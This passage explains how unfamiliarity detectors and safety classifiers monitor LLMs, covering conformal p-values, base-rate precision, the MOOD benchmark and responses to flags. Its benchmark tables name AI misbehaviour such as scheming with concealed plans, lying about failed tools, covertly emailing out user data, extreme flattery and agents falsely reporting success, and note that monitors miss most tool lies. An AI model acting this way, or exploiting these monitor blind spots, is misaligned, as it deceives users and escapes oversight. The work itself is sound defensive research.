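The researchers repeat this at layers 7, 15 and 22 and merge the three p-values by doubling their average. Doubling keeps the false alarm rate within the limit however the layers are related, but it makes the detector less likely to flag a question. For example, p-values of 0.02, 0.04 and 0.09 merge to 0.10, so the detector doesn't flag the question at a 5% limit, even though two of the layers would have flagged it on their own.

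| Model | Novel questions | AUROC, layer 7 only | AUROC, three layers merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| EYE-LLaMA | COVID-19 research | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| EYE-LLaMA | Medical entrance exams | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| MentaLLaMA | COVID-19 research | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| MentaLLaMA | Medical entrance exams | 0.94 | 0.96 |

Gupta and colleagues also report AUROCs of only 0.53 to 0.73 for the layer-7 score before its conversion to a p-value. The conversion keeps inputs in the same order apart from ties, so it can't account for a rise of 0.20 or more. The two tests probably differed in some other way, perhaps in how they treated questions whose answers never changed.

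Question format may explain part of the success. Answers to multiple-choice questions changed more easily than answers to open-ended ones. The exam set has only multiple-choice questions, while EYE-LLaMA's reference data contains both kinds.

False alarms stayed within the limit for EYE-LLaMA at every value of α from 0 to 0.5. For MentaLLaMA they exceeded it at some of the higher values, which the researchers attribute to held-back data that represented the training data poorly. If the answer doesn't change at any of the three layers, as happened with 3% of EYE-LLaMA's questions, the detector has no score and treats the question as familiar. The method also takes a lot of computation, since one question can require up to 18 extra answers and 18 comparisons by the other model.

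### When the inputs that matter are rare

Suppose a service receives 100,000 inputs, and the model will handle 100 of them badly. The detector has a false alarm rate of 1% and a recall of 60%.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| The 100 inputs that matter | 60 | 40 |
| The other 99,900 | 999 | 98,901 |

Of the 1,059 flags, 60 are right, so the detector's precision, the share of its flags that are right, is about 6%. In general,

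precision = recall × r / (recall × r + false alarm rate × (1 − r)),

where r is the share of inputs that matter. Perfect recall would raise the precision only to 9%, while cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1% at the same recall would raise it to 38%. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this point about software that looks for break-ins on computer systems, and argued that the false alarm rate is what limits its performance.

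AUROC doesn't depend on r, so it doesn't reveal this problem. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) tested detectors for AI agents under an attacker's control. One had an AUROC of 0.879, but with its threshold set to catch 80% of attacks, it raised 12.2 false alerts for every true one when attacks made up 2% of cases. Precision also depended heavily on which harmless cases were in the test, because the detectors flagged some kinds much more often than others.

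The same arithmetic applies to tools that look for fabricated references in academic papers. *HALLMARK* (2026) estimates that if 2% of references are fabricated, only 4% of the flags from OpenAI's GPT-5.1 would be correct. By the formula above, the model was only about twice as likely to flag a fabricated reference as a genuine one.

An operator can also limit the share of flags that are false, which Hennhöfer and colleagues consider more useful when people have to investigate each flag. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure does this for a batch of m inputs. It sorts their p-values from lowest to highest, finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most kα/m, and flags the k inputs with the lowest p-values. Bates and colleagues prove that with conformal p-values the expected share of false flags is at most α, again on average over held-back samples.

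If the inputs that matter are rare, the procedure may flag nothing. With 10,000 held-back inputs, the smallest possible p-value is 1/10,001. In a batch of 100,000 with α = 0.2, the procedure flags inputs with that p-value only if at least 50 of them share it. About ten familiar inputs will get that p-value by chance, so about 40 of the 100 inputs that matter would have to get it too.

### Misbehaviour missing from the training data

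A safety classifier estimates the probability that a conversation is unsafe. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* measures how much an unfamiliarity score helps with kinds of harm that were missing from the classifier's training data. Its benchmark is named MOOD, for Misalignment Out Of Distribution.

Commercial safety classifiers would be poor test subjects because their training data already covers a vast range of misbehaviour. Finding several kinds that are new to them would take substantial research, and developers would probably add those kinds to the next version's training data. The researchers instead trained their own classifiers on about 85,000 labelled conversations, deliberately leaving out seven kinds of misbehaviour. The underlying language models' pretraining data may still have included descriptions of such behaviour. The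 researchers argue that a classifier learns what counts as safe mostly from its later training, so leaving out the examples at that stage is a fair way to simulate unfamiliar misbehaviour.

Another language model checked samples for leaks. It found the excluded behaviour in at least 92.8% of each test sample but usually in less than 1% of each training sample. The highest training figure was 7.8%, for controlling advice, and the researchers attributed most of the training matches to errors by the checking model.

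To combine the signals, they add the scores,

combined score = classifier score + λ × unfamiliarity score,

and choose λ without any novel examples. They take the largest λ that doesn't reduce the share of familiar kinds of harm caught at a 1% false alarm rate. This gives unfamiliarity as much weight as possible without loss on the harms the classifier already knows. The threshold comes from 2,160 safe conversations of the familiar kind, so about 22 of them lie above it.

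The table gives the share of conversations caught by a classifier based on Google's Gemma 2 9B at that threshold.

| Unsafe conversations | Number | Classifier alone | With Mahalanobis distance | With distance and perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 583 | 46.3% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| Lying about failed or missing tools | 1,458 | 0.6% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Hidden tool use, such as emailing out a user's data | 1,488 | 2.8% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
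| Insecure code | 1,998 | 0.0% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Scheming, with a concealed harmful plan | 1,006 | 37.1% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Extreme flattery | 2,203 | 49.9% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Controlling advice that harms the user | 1,499 | 82.7% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| *Familiar kinds of harm* | 784 | 90.8% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| Published average | | 38.8% | 44.8% | 45.7% |

The published averages include the familiar kinds of harm. Over the seven held-out kinds alone, the classifier caught 31.3%, and adding both detectors raised this to 39.2%. The gain also depends on how many false alarms an operator accepts. The best combination improved the published average by 2.3 points at a 0.5% false alarm rate and by 12.2 points at 2%.

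Detection stayed near zero for three kinds. In a conversation about a failed tool, only a few tokens are unusual, so averaging hides them, just as it hides the strange clause in a long contract. The exact figures are uncertain. For lying about tools, the benchmark's online leaderboard, MOOD Bench, gives 17.4% instead of 2.7% when the classifier uses Mahalanobis distance. Either way, the classifier misses most of the lies.

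Other ways of improving the classifier had mixed results. Five classifiers together did no better than one, because their scores were highly correlated. Training on the six other held-out kinds raised the share caught from 37.1% to 81.6% for scheming conversations, but only from 0% to 1.9% for insecure code. The paper's claim that an unfamiliarity score beats a classifier with 20 times more parameters holds for Qwen2.5 but not for Gemma 2, where the 2B classifier with both detectors averaged 34.8% and the 27B classifier alone averaged 40.4%.

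The distance worked best on the last token's hidden state in the trained classifier. With the pretrained model's hidden states, the average never exceeded 40.0%. The pretrained model is often better for detecting text from another dataset, but here the inputs are unfamiliar because of how the assistant behaves, and training on safety labels seems to sharpen the relevant features.

### Harmless inputs that look new

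An unfamiliarity score also flags unusual but harmless conversations. The Swahili texts that Mahalanobis distance wrongly flagged came from this benchmark, whose researchers translated 500 safe conversations into Swahili. The classifier alone flagged none of them. It flagged 10.9% with perplexity added and 98.4% with Mahalanobis distance added. Adding 20 Swahili conversations to the reference data reduced the 98.4% to 7.6% with no loss of recall.

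A simplified calculation shows why so few examples can matter so much. Suppose 20,000 reference conversations have variance 1 along some direction, and Swahili conversations lie 100 units from the reference mean along it. Their squared distance divided by the variance is 10,000. Adding 20 of them to the reference data raises the variance to about 11, which reduces the result to about 909.

The wider variance applies to harmful Swahili conversations too, so the detector becomes less likely to flag them. The unchanged recall doesn't rule this out, because none of the benchmark's unsafe test sets consists of harmful conversations in Swahili. After such a repair, the classifier itself has to work in the new language, which an operator should test separately.

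The limit on false alarms does not protect small groups of users, because it applies to familiar traffic as a whole. If 0.5% of a service's harmless conversations are in Swahili, flagging 98.4% of the Swahili ones adds only about half a percentage point to the overall false alarm rate. An operator who watches only the overall rate could lock out nearly every Swahili speaker without noticing. Reporting the rate by language, region and type of request would reveal the problem.

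Some systems judge whether a prompt is safe by its unfamiliarity alone. Ganguly and colleagues fit their detector only to safe text. It measures how a new prompt relates to its nearest safe neighbours under each of three embedding models, and flags prompts with unusual measurements. The paper reports false alarm rates at thresholds that catch 95% of each harmful collection. An operator without harmful examples can't find those thresholds and would have to set one from safe text, without knowing what share of harmful prompts it would catch.

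The detector's results depended heavily on the kind of harm. To catch 95% of the harmful requests in the AdvBench collection, it flagged 15.8% of safe prompts. To catch the same share in XSTest, it had to flag 81.4%. When the safe reference text contained a lot of profanity, none of the tested methods could tell it from the harmful text much better than chance.

They also tested the detector on harmless prompts that sound dangerous. As in the Swahili repair, they added examples to the reference data, this time 3,500 of these prompts. At the threshold that caught 95% of toxic prompts, the detector still flagged 22.2% of the held-back harmless prompts. Meta's Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier, flagged 14.8%. This evidence better supports using unfamiliarity alongside a safety classifier than using it alone.

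### What to do with a flag

The right response to a flag depends on how many flags are false and how serious each mistake is. In the example with 100,000 inputs, any response applies to 60 correctly flagged inputs and 999 falsely flagged ones.

Withholding the answer is the safest choice when a wrong one could do serious harm, as with advice on drug doses. It also requires no extra computation, and a detector that reads the output can stop an answer partway. Ganguly and colleagues ran their check every 20 tokens during generation, which slowed a batch of 5,000 prompts by 6%. In the example, though, withholding would deny 999 users an answer that was probably fine.

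A warning lets users see the answer and judge it for themselves. It works best when it gives a reason, for example that the operator has tested the assistant only on billing questions in English. But about 94% of the warnings in the example would be unnecessary, and people soon learn to ignore such warnings. Warnings are more useful where unfamiliar inputs are common or where the model's confidence is also low.

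Sending flagged inputs to a person suits decisions with serious consequences and few flags. At five minutes each, the 1,059 flags would take 88 hours to review. Review is more efficient when failures are more common. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) tested a detector for AI agents that report success on a task they have failed. Reviewing the 10% of runs with the highest scores would find 72% of these false reports, and half of the reviewed runs would contain one. These figures imply that about 7% of all runs contained a false report, compared with 0.1% in the example. Even so, the paper recommends using the detector to choose which runs people review rather than letting it act alone.

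False alarms do less harm when flagged inputs go to a stronger model, because the user still gets an answer. If the stronger model costs ten times as much per answer, sending it 1,059 flagged inputs adds about 11% to the cost of answering all 100,000. If the first model is specialised, as MetaMath is, the second can be a more general one. For safety screening, Ganguly and colleagues suggest passing borderline prompts to a slower method that can reason about the user's intent. The operator still has to test the second model on flagged inputs, because it may share the first one's weaknesses.

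An operator can combine these responses by using two limits. Inputs with a p-value above 0.001 and up to 0.01 might go to the stronger model, and those at 0.001 or below to a person. With 100,000 mostly familiar inputs, around 900 would go to the stronger model and around 100 to a person. The lower limit needs at least 999 held-back inputs to work, and several thousand to be reliable.

Adding harmless flagged inputs to the reference data stops the same false alarm from recurring, as it did with Swahili. Someone has to check them first, since adding everything the detector flags would make it accept inputs it should catch. Harmful examples belong in the safety classifier's training data instead. The operator then refits the detector and sets the threshold again, using inputs that include the new kind and were not used for fitting.

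If the detector is there to warn that a calibration measurement may not apply, the operator also has to grade the model's answers to the new inputs before adding those inputs to the reference set. Otherwise the detector would stop flagging them while users still saw a confidence figure measured on other questions.
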